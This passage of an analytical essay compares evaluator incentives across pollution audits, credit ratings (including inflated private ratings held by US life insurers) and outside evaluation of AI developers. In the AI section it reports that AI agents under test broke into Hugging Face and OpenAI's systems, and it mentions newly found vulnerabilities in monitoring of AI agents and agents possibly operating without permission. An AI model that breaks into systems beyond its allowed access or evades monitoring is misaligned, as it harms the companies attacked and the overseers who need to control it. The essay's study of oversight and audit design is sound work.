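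Of the two studies, only Vannutelli's leaves transfers from other levels of government out of the surplus. Barone and colleagues also include towns in regions that the reform did not cover, and their data range from a deficit of about €21,000 per person to a surplus of about €52,000. Vannutelli limited the influence of such extremes. These differences might explain why the results conflict, but they don't show whether the towns' finances actually improved.

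The disagreement shows why the Gujarat researchers' back-checks were so useful. If a town's reported surplus falls after a new auditor arrives, its finances may be worse, or it may be reporting them more honestly. We cannot easily tell which without an independent measurement of those finances. Towns may have changed both their behavior, as Vannutelli's tax results suggest, and their reporting, as the Benford results suggest.

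In a later summary of her results, Vannutelli reports that the improvement was greater where auditors had more expertise. Random assignment that ignores expertise could therefore replace a biased expert with an independent auditor who misses the problem. The Italian law reduces this risk by requiring auditors of larger towns to have more experience. Large towns still disliked the system, and in 2019 they won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

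### What a second measurement can check

A back-checker in Gujarat could return to the same boiler 10 days after the auditor and measure the same pollutant. Readings might differ because emissions vary from day to day, but an honest auditor's average over many visits should match the back-checker's. An auditor who invented numbers therefore risked being caught within weeks.

Nobody can measure a bond's chance of default this way. A second agency can offer another estimate, but the bond provides no new evidence until something happens to the borrower. That may take years, which greatly weakens the threat of exposure. In the earlier example, an agency that earned 1 for an inflated rating and stood to lose 8 if exposed was honest when the chance of exposure was 20%, but not when it was 10%. Back-checking one verdict in five provides that 20% chance within two weeks. A default with a 10% chance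 may also be ten years away, and at 5% interest the delay cuts the agency's expected loss from 0.8 to about 0.5 in today's money.

Accuracy is even harder to judge when the risk is a rare disaster. If a national fall in house prices has a 1% chance of happening each year, an agency that ignores the danger has about a 90% chance of going ten years without being found out. Rating more mortgage securities does not provide more evidence, because the same fall would reveal all the mistakes at once.

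A regulator could still check the parts of a rating that concern the present. Inspectors could phone a random sample of employers to see whether borrowers earn the income listed in their loan files. A second team could rerun the agency's model, or rate the deal without knowing the original rating. These checks might have caught S&P when it approved larger AAA tranches than its own model supported. But they would have missed the larger error about house prices, because a second team using the same model and data would have repeated it.

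Pay for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. In Gujarat, auditors counted as accurate if their readings agreed with a physical measurement. If a regulator paid rating agencies for agreeing with a second agency, each would have a reason to predict the other's rating. An agency that took the danger of a housing crash seriously in 2005 would probably have lost its bonus for disagreeing with a more optimistic second agency.

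## Why do ratings still look inflated when the investor wants them high?

Regulators use bond ratings to decide how much capital an American life insurer must hold, so a high rating saves an insurer money even if the insurer doesn't believe it. At the end of 2025, US life insurers held about $480 billion of debt whose ratings the public cannot see. Three studies from 2026 conclude that many of these ratings are too high.

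### What a higher rating is worth

Regulators treat private ratings, also called private letter ratings, like public ones. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate insurance rules, sets a capital charge for each rating. The charge is the percentage of a bond's value that the insurer must hold in capital to absorb losses, before an adjustment for diversification. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six categories with twenty:

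| Rating | Charge before 2021 | Charge since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A- | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB | 1.26% | about 1.5% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB- | 4.46% | 6.02% |

Under the old rule, an insurer could buy an A- bond instead of a AAA bond and earn more interest without holding more capital. The new scale mostly closed this loophole. But *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new scale also made a lenient rating more valuable, because nearly every notch now changes how much capital the insurer must hold.

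Suppose an insurer buys a $100 million bond that deserves a BB+ rating. It must hold $3.15 million of capital against the bond, but only about $1.5 million if an agency rates it BBB. The inflated rating lowers the capital requirement, but the bond still pays the higher interest of a riskier bond. In 2023 and 2024, the gap between BBB and BB bonds was roughly 0.9 percentage points. With that gap, the insurer would earn $900,000 a year more than on a bond that deserves BBB, while holding the same capital.

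### Who orders these ratings, and who pays?

*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, describes private letter ratings as paid for by investors. Gschossmann and colleagues write that agencies give these ratings to the issuer or to a narrow group of investors. KBRA discloses that issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters pay for its ratings, while Egan-Jones (2026) says its ratings are paid for primarily by investors.

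These accounts are compatible if practice differs between agencies and between deals. None of the 2026 studies reports separate results for ratings paid for by insurers and ratings paid for by issuers, so they are not a clean test of investor payment. But who pays may matter less here than elsewhere, because a borrower that wants to sell its debt to insurers knows they prefer a high rating, so both sides want one.

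Small agencies rate most private securities. The three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 in both 2019 and 2023, while specialized agencies went from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by the trade magazine Institutional Investor. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. Several ratings may concern the same borrower, but the pace leaves little time to examine an unfamiliar company carefully.

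### Which insurers turned to private ratings

Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. Zawacki (2026), writing for S&P Global, links the growth of these ratings to the expansion of private debt markets and insurers' search for higher yields. Both are plausible reasons to hold privately rated debt, but neither explains why insurers would use more of it when a new rule raised their capital charges.

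Drexler and Polacek tested this by applying the new charges to the bonds each insurer held in 2017. Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases held more privately rated debt as early as 2018, and the effect peaked in 2021. They found no clear effect among smaller insurers, which may have had fewer staff to plan around the rule.

Gschossmann and colleagues ran a similar test with insurers' holdings from the end of 2020. When the new rule raised one insurer's average charge by 0.16 percentage points more than another's, the privately rated share of its bonds rose by 0.77 percentage points more. The average share before the rule was only 1.57%. The response was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare.

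The rule most affected insurers that already favored the riskiest bonds in each category, so they might have moved into private debt anyway. But Gschossmann and colleagues found that the increase came from bonds with private ratings, including some sold publicly, and not from privately sold bonds with public ratings. If insurers had simply wanted private debt, we would expect them to have bought more of those too.

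The two studies disagree about timing. Gschossmann and colleagues found no significant difference between insurers before the rule took effect, then a growing one through 2024. Drexler and Polacek found a response three years earlier, which they attribute to insurers learning of the planned charges in 2017. In their data the effect had vanished by 2025, perhaps because regulators had begun to demand written explanations of private ratings. But total holdings kept growing, so insurers less affected by the rule may have caught up.

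### Higher yields and more defaults

Drexler and Polacek examined about 57,000 bonds that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating and similar features. That gap is roughly the difference in interest between an A- bond and a BBB- bond, which is rated three notches lower.

Investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell, but credit ratings are not meant to measure how easily a bond sells. Drexler and Polacek therefore looked at defaults and sales separately. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of privately rated ones defaulted each year, against 0.09% of publicly rated ones. After controlling for the bonds' ratings and other features, they estimate that the default rate over the sample period was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds, equivalent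 to about one notch of inflation. The difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer half of the sample, and they found no difference in the riskier half.

Privately rated bonds were also harder to sell. Dealers handled 76% of insurers' sales of publicly issued bonds with public ratings, but only 21% of those with private ratings. Drexler and Polacek estimate that selling all of insurers' holdings of one issue cost about 0.47 percentage points more in yield if the rating was private, though part of this estimate is not statistically significant. They estimate that the extra default risk corresponds to roughly 0.57 points of yield. By these estimates, rating inflation accounts for less than half of the 1.26 points.

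The default figures also call for caution. They come from only 64 private and 172 public defaults, and one company may account for several. Drexler and Polacek also count a bond as defaulted once it falls into the NAIC's lowest category, which includes some bonds that have not missed a payment. A privately rated bond's category normally depends on the private rating itself, so an agency that was slow to downgrade would hide some defaults, and the true difference could be larger.

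When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield spread instead of the same rating, the extra defaults almost disappeared. Buyers had apparently recognized the risk that the rating did not show and demanded more interest for it, but the capital rule does not adjust for that risk.

### Two ratings for the same borrower

Privately rated borrowers tend to be riskier, and controls for a bond's visible features may miss part of that risk. Gschossmann and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing bonds from the same company at the same time. On average, the privately rated bond carried a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated one, roughly the difference between BBB or BBB+ and BB+. Their yields were not significantly different, so buyers seem to have thought the two bonds were about equally risky.

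They found a similar difference, about 1.8 points, when the same bond changed from one kind of rating to the other. This is a close comparison, but few bonds can be compared this way, because only about 0.1% of publicly rated bonds switch to a private rating from one year to the next.

The average can also mislead because capital charges rise steeply near the bottom of the rating scale. Moving a bond from BB- to BB+ lowers the charge by 2.9 percentage points, while moving one from A- to AAA lowers it by only 0.9. A few generous ratings of speculative-grade bonds could therefore produce much of the 1.9-point difference. Gschossmann and colleagues apply their estimates to all $418 billion of privately rated bonds that life insurers held at the end of 2024 and conclude that insurers avoided $7 billion to $8 billion in charges. That total is less certain than the finding that the same borrower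 tends to get a better private rating.

### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that insurers were about twice as likely to write down privately rated bonds as other bonds with the same rating. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, this means that private ratings were two to three notches too high. The loss rates were below 1%, but these were fairly calm years. The economists estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance.

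In a reply published by KBRA, which sells private ratings, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that insurers can record one without the other. This is true, so the Columbia figures are a rough guide to default risk. But Drexler and Polacek used a measure closer to default and also found that private ratings were too high.

However, the studies differ on which ratings are too high. According to Cox and colleagues, Columbia's strongest results concern speculative-grade bonds, which make up about a tenth of the privately rated total. Drexler and Polacek found inflated ratings among the safer bonds. Both studies also rely on the same insurers' filings, so neither is a fully independent confirmation of the other.

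Cox and colleagues also note that the study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million, although lenders to privately rated borrowers may recover more when a borrower gets into trouble. In Gschossmann and colleagues' data, 42% of privately rated bonds by value are secured by collateral, against 25% of publicly rated ones. A secured bond may deserve a higher grade than its chance of default suggests if the rating measures expected loss, but collateral does little to justify a higher grade if the rating measures only the chance of default.

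They also object that Li, Oh and Ricciardi infer inflation rather than observe it. The three economists measure how far down the public scale one must go to find the same rate of write-downs, and get 2.5 to 3.3 notches. This estimate depends on a stable relationship between public ratings and write-downs, and small samples make it imprecise. But nobody can observe the rating a bond truly deserved, so any estimate of inflation has to be inferred. The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the inflation, but not to dismiss the finding.

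KBRA's own ratings may still have been accurate, since the data do not show which agency issued each rating. KBRA separately reports that its private and public ratings were almost equally stable, at 96.1% and 96%. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because an inflated rating is stable if nobody lowers it. The Columbia study found that privately rated bonds were downgraded less often even though insurers wrote them down more.

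Cox and colleagues make a stronger case that the problem is small for the industry as a whole. They put the Columbia estimate at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the capital that US life insurers hold. But the risk is concentrated. At the end of 2024, six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds by value, so their policyholders can't take much reassurance from the industry average.

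### The commissioners' withdrawn estimate

The NAIC has its own office that grades some of the securities insurers hold. In a June 2024 report, it compared its staff's grades for 109 securities with the private ratings they later received. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, and the gap was larger for smaller agencies. The insurance industry objected, and in May 2025 the NAIC withdrew the report for "further editorial work". It had published no replacement by June 2026, according to The Royal Gazette.

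The 109 securities were probably not typical. An insurer that was happy with the NAIC's grade had little reason to order another, so the sample probably contains many bonds that the staff had graded harshly. As with ratings shopping, the gap could appear even if both evaluators were honest. The staff may also have been too strict. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how inflated private ratings are overall.

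But the same selection is a problem for regulators, because it lets insurers replace a grade they dislike. Institutional Investor reports that the Columbia study found a similar pattern in more recent data. When a bond moved from the NAIC's own grading to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell.

### When the reader doesn't need the truth

Life insurers lose money when their bonds default, but they can study a borrower themselves and demand more interest, as the higher yields suggest they do. They need the agency to provide a grade that lowers their capital charge. The regulator and the policyholders are the ones who rely on that grade being accurate, but they neither choose the agency nor pay it.

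Moving payment from the issuer to the reader therefore helps only if the reader gains from an accurate rating. Drexler and Polacek use this point to explain why their results differ from earlier ones, such as Jiang and colleagues' finding that S&P was stricter when investors paid. Those investors wanted ratings to help them decide what to buy. Gschossmann and colleagues also cite 2024 research that found an optimistic bias in Egan-Jones's ratings, even though investors are its main customers.

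Secrecy may also explain some of the inflation. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) uses a model to show that trading in a borrower's credit risk disciplines rating agencies because the price exposes their errors, but few outsiders can compare a private rating with a market price. The evidence doesn't show how much inflation would remain if agencies had to publish these ratings but insurers still wanted them high. It also doesn't show that insurers get more generous ratings than issuers would, only that having an investor as the customer is not enough to make a rating accurate.

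### What regulators have done since

To make private ratings more transparent to regulators, the NAIC has required insurers since 2022 to submit the rating agency's written reasons for each one. If an insurer cannot, the NAIC may treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. It first enforced this rule at the end of 2024.

Since January 1, 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have also been able to contest a rating they consider unreasonable. They can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds, compare the bond's yield with those of bonds in the same category, or assess the bond themselves. Drexler and Polacek found that yields predicted defaults better than private ratings did, which supports using yields as a check. But a bond may pay more because it is hard to sell, so a high yield should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic downgrade.

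This power lets someone who wants an accurate rating make the final decision. Its effect will depend on how many ratings the staff can examine and how often they overrule them. The NAIC is also developing a way to test rating agencies and may bar those with persistent problems.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that the dominance of small agencies in private ratings could inflate those ratings. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that by June 2026 the bank had also warned that private ratings seem "systematically" inflated compared with public ones.

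Egan-Jones has drawn the most attention from officials. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it about its methods, staffing and commercial incentives. That October it applied to the SEC to regain its registrations for asset-backed and government securities. The SEC opened a formal review in March 2026 and rejected the application in August. Egan-Jones says the decision does not affect its registrations to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions, or its recognition by the NAIC. Insurers can therefore still use its private ratings of corporate debt to set their capital.

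## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluators of AI developers?

AI developers usually decide whether an outside evaluator may examine a new model, which evaluator does so, how much it sees and what it may publish. They have less control over evaluators' income than bond issuers have over rating agencies' income, because some leading evaluators refuse developers' money. Developers can still influence these evaluators through their control over selection, access and publication.

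Outside evaluators test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. They also review developers' safety claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full time at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits of developers. Several of them work for evaluators that might carry out those audits, so they have a stake in the proposal but also first-hand knowledge of the current arrangements.

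### Who holds the four powers

A manufacturer usually needs a rating before investors will buy its bonds, but an AI developer can sell a model that no outsider has tested. A developer that expects a bad verdict can therefore skip outside evaluation instead of looking for a lenient evaluator. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic work regularly with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers cannot check the assessors' qualifications or their other ties to the company.

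Donors and developers both fund outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Elizabeth Barnes of METR points out that refusing fees is expensive because METR has to compete with the developers for staff.

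Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, generally charges a market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, under its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Rating agencies had no such rule for mortgage deals. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. This is a sensible precaution, since Enron paid its auditor $27 million for consulting on top of $25 million for the audit, and the auditor stood to lose both. But a client that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire another evaluator next time.

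Donors can influence an evaluator too. The *Funders* list of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, includes a $22.7 million gift from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous may prefer to fund evaluators that find danger, which would bias evaluators in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. Epoch AI and METR both name their main donors, so readers can at least take that possible bias into account.

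Developers have the most control over access. Evaluators usually send questions to a model and study its answers. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to do this before launch. They almost never see the training data or the model's internal workings. They may not know which model they are testing, because a developer sometimes substitutes a weaker version without telling them when its computers are overloaded.

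Developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential, so outsiders rarely know whether the developer could have stopped the evaluator from publishing a bad result.

### Six days at OpenAI

One investigation is an exception, because the investigators published their terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and could not do.

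OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. OpenAI set the period, from June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded whether the agents' behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. So the report leaves out some of what a customer or regulator would most want to know, even if all its answers are correct.

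OpenAI also supplied the evidence. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 records of agents' actions and thoughts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected that this was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back with a broader set of 1,196 records. To check the new set, they took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the senders in the records. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check whether a developer has withheld evidence, though it works only within the period the developer allows. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

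OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

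METR took no payment for this work, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which the investigators needed because the records were too long for people to read. Credits spent on investigating OpenAI give METR little reason to favor the company. However, METR also uses free credits from developers for its own research and engineering, and those are closer to income. The $400,000 is less than 1% of what METR had just raised. METR could replace the credits with donors' money, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's records.

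### When access works like a fee

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

We can compare this pressure with a fee. Suppose that another visit to a developer is worth 10 to an evaluator, and that publishing a critical paragraph raises the chance of losing the visit from 10% to 30%. The paragraph then costs the evaluator:

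(30% − 10%) × 10 = 2

The evaluator has the same reason to omit the paragraph as if the developer had offered it 2 to do so. It will publish the paragraph only if it values doing so at more than 2, for the sake of its readers or its reputation.

Evaluators also have few other developers to turn to if one excludes them. They could not meet a limit on access like the SEC's 10% limit on revenue from one client if only four or five companies made the most advanced models.

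This pressure is in one way easier to defend than a fee. A rating agency that inflated a grade kept the money, but an evaluator that softens a paragraph may sincerely think the public will learn more from several investigations than from one harsh report. In the example, if the paragraph is worth 1 to readers and the next visit is worth 10, the evaluator is right to leave the paragraph out. However, readers can't check this judgment because they don't know what was left out, and the evaluator also benefits from the omission.

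For METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so METR could assess whether AI agents might start operating inside the companies without permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR rightly considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But readers may still miss important information, because the companies could redact their own information and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of that information.

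Letting a company leave unannounced after seeing its private report has the same effect as letting an issuer hide a low rating. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth left. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. Omitting weak claims is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, since credit ratings are mainly used to compare borrowers.

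An evaluator doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. These three are the nearest AI equivalent of unsolicited credit ratings, but they cannot cover a company's internal safeguards or unreleased models.

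There is also evidence that criticism doesn't necessarily end the relationship. In March 2026, METR announced that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and Anthropic continued to work with METR. In October, two months after the Hugging Face report, METR published similar findings about OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring.

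In September 2026, between those two reports on OpenAI, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The test at OpenAI fits that pledge, but Anthropic had allowed a three-week test of the same kind six months before it. A stronger sign of change would be a right for evaluators to enter that the developer could not withdraw. METR's announcements up to early November mention no such right.

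### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of developers could choose their best result by privately testing several versions of a model before release and retracting any scores they didn't want. The paper identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

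Voters had no reason to please Meta, so this is shopping rather than catering. If the 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

Some versions are better than others, and a developer may reasonably release its best one. If luck and differences in quality each account for half of the variance in scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real, and the rest would tend to disappear if new users voted. Defenders of private testing can therefore argue that companies have to compare versions somewhere, and that a leaderboard can correct for luck by counting only votes cast after release.

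Developers with more data from the arena can also train a model to suit its voters, a problem that new votes would not correct. The researchers found that even limited extra data could improve a model's performance by up to 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, a test built from similar material. This was the largest gain, and it was measured on ArenaHard rather than the arena itself, so it doesn't show how far any company's ranking rose. But it supports their conclusion that a high score can partly reflect fitting the leaderboard rather than general quality.

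Leaderboard operators can address shopping more easily than financial regulators can, because they know how many versions each developer has submitted. They could publish that number and every score. Safety evaluators are in a weaker position if their tests are public, because a developer can test many versions itself and submit only the one that does best.

### Laws that let the developer choose

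Some lawmakers want private bodies to verify developers' safety under government supervision. In the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's version, called "regulatory markets", developers have to pay for oversight by government-licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, who compares the idea to bank supervision, has proposed a version called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. In these proposals, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers.

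Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say specialists could revise their standards faster, and competition would push them to improve. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts much of this but objects that under the American schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

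| Scheme | Status | Private body | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | enacted in spring 2026 | up to five IVOs approved by the consumer-protection department | help in court, but not a full shield |
| California's SB 813 | enacted in September 2026 | an organization accredited by the attorney general | in the bill Weil described, a shield from tort liability |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | introduced in the House in July 2026 | licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers | compliance with a duty on the largest developers |
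| EU code of practice | voluntary, with many signatories | independent outside evaluators | a presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act |

In July, Weil thought SB 813 had failed for the session but expected similar proposals to return. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU code requires signatories to undergo independent evaluation only if they can find qualified evaluators. This limits the requirement while qualified evaluators are so few, and it leaves the developer to find them. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026.

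These rewards could make a lenient verdict far more valuable to a developer. A favorable report today may help its reputation, but a certificate it could use to win a lawsuit could save it a great deal of money. Investment-grade ratings likewise became more valuable once banks needed them to satisfy regulators.

Weil also argues that a liability shield gives a developer less reason to be careful. Suppose a $5 million precaution would prevent $20 million of expected damage to other people. A developer that has to pay for the damage will take the precaution. If a certificate protects it from lawsuits and the certifier's standard doesn't require the precaution, the developer can skip it and save the $5 million. This objection is weaker in places like Connecticut, where certification helps a developer in court but doesn't remove liability.

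Developers could also shop among honest verifiers. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a developer that should fail. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can try all five, the chance that at least one will pass it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If a rule made every application public, regulators could see when a developer had failed four times. Requiring the developer to commit to one verifier in advance would prevent it from trying several until one passed it, though a lenient verifier would still attract more clients.

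### Whether a license can keep verifiers strict

Supporters of IVOs expect the government to revoke the licenses of verifiers that are too lenient. Weil replies that this brings back the problem IVOs are supposed to solve. A government that can judge verifiers' technical decisions and resist pressure from powerful companies could do much of the verification itself.

This is a serious objection, but it overstates how much the government would need to know. Repeating a sample of tests is easier than designing every test and examining every model. A regulator could hire a second team to repeat some of a verifier's tests on the same model, much like the back-checks on pollution audits in Gujarat.

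The threat to revoke a license would be weak without such checks. A regulator that checked only whether an IVO had followed its own procedures could leave a consistently lenient IVO in business. The SEC likewise does not judge rating agencies' methods.

### An insurer with its own money at stake

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying. The insurer would pay for harm the developer causes to others, so it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. It could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or hire an independent evaluator that would answer to the insurer instead of the developer. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay its claims.

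If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that charges $5 million because its evaluator was too optimistic loses an average of $5 million a year before other expenses, so it has a reason to find a better evaluator.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers that needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster don't want it to burn down their own house, so they demand a reliable certificate. A company that buys an AI model has less reason to insist on tests for dangers to strangers, such as cyberattacks on other businesses. This argument is persuasive for those dangers, but for mistakes that mainly harm the customer, a verifier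 paid by the developer might work about as well as one paid by a toaster manufacturer.

Insurance would not end shopping, because the developer would still choose the insurer. If five insurers honestly estimate the same risk and the developer takes the cheapest offer, it will tend to pick the insurer that underestimates the risk most. With normally distributed errors, the lowest of five estimates is about 1.16 standard deviations too low on average. But insurers bear the losses from underestimating risk, so experienced ones add a margin to allow for it. This is a clear advantage over an IVO, which collects its fee even if it underestimates the risk.

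If accidents are rare, an insurer that misjudges the risk may not discover the mistake for a decade or more. By then, the employees who sold the policy may have collected their bonuses and left. Merrill Lynch and UBS also had their own capital at stake in the CDOs they kept before 2008, but that did not make their assessments accurate.

Weil considers bearing risk necessary for good verification, though he concedes that it is not sufficient. The Gujarat experiment is evidence that it is not necessary, since the auditors there became much more accurate without having to pay for any pollution damage. If someone can check an evaluator's work soon afterward, the evaluator can have a reason to be accurate without insuring the harm. Insurance is more useful where nobody can check the work until an accident happens.

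Insurers also lack a record of large AI accidents from which to calculate premiums. Weil answers that they insured satellites before any had been lost, and that they could charge more where the evidence is thin. Developers would then have a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate. He may be right that insurers would offer a price, but a high price can reflect the insurer's ignorance as well as the system's danger. An insurer that can't tell which of two developers is safer will charge both the same, so the safer one gets no reward.

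### Catastrophes too large to insure

The largest possible disasters are a harder problem for insurance. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Suppose a disaster of that size has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected cost is $16 billion a year. But an insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is:

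0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million

A premium based on what the insurer could lose would cover less than 0.1% of the expected harm. Weil acknowledges that an insurer has little more at stake in such a disaster than a paid auditor does.

He also proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that the government directly oversee the dangers that premiums do not reflect. If one leading developer caused a catastrophe, he suggests, all of them could share the cost, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. The government could also cover losses above what insurers can pay, as it does for terrorism.

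Shared liability would give each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but even their combined assets might cover only a small part of $16 trillion. Government coverage would help victims but wouldn't make the insurer more careful. Direct oversight might do so, but it requires technical expertise that Weil, in criticizing IVOs, doubts the government has. If the government can acquire enough expertise to oversee catastrophic risks, it could also use that expertise to check IVOs.

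Weil would also let courts impose punitive damages after a near miss. Courts could then punish dangerous conduct without waiting for a disaster, but they would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a company's carelessness had created a 1% or a 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in damage, which would change the expected harm from $10 billion to $100 million.

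His best reply is that the same precautions often reduce both kinds of risk. Stronger containment, for example, makes an AI agent less likely to break into another company, and it might also prevent something much worse. This seems right for hacking, where insurers can learn from small accidents. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model could help an attacker without causing any small claims beforehand.

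### A levy and an assigned evaluator

Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of money, including a levy on the whole industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. They suggest that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. A 0.1% levy on an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its six-month campaign.

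A levy prevents a developer from cutting off an evaluator's income, but the developer could still choose the evaluator. To remove both powers, a regulator would have to choose the evaluator instead. The US Senate's proposed ratings board would have removed only the issuer's power to choose its rating agency.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Where does the money come from? | What can a lenient evaluator lose? |
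|---|---|---|---|
| METR's voluntary reviews | the developer and METR | donors | its reputation |
| Licensed IVO | usually the developer | usually the developer | its license |
| Mandatory insurance | the insurer that the developer hired | the developer's premium | the insurer's business |
| Levy and assignment | a regulator | all developers | future assignments |

Random assignment would be difficult because there are few evaluators and they specialize. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, for example, and Apollo on deception. If a lottery assigned Apollo to assess a model's knowledge of viruses, the evaluation would be independent but probably poor. The regulator would need to match evaluators to risks, and for some risks it might have only one or two candidates. Having the regulator choose would stop the developer from shopping for a favorable evaluator, but with so few candidates, the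 regulator would find it hard to replace a bad one.

Having a regulator assign evaluators also doesn't guarantee that they can get access to records or publish their findings. The August investigation would have changed little if a regulator had chosen the investigator but OpenAI could still limit the dates, select the records and remove passages. The law would have to let assigned evaluators demand relevant records and publish their conclusions, with limited exceptions for security and trade secrets. It would also have to stop the government from using its control over assignments to punish evaluators for politically inconvenient findings.

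Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because the evidence is so limited. Brundage's coauthors include Weil, Ball and Bri Treece of Fathom, who are on both sides of the dispute over IVOs.

### Where the comparison with rating agencies is weak

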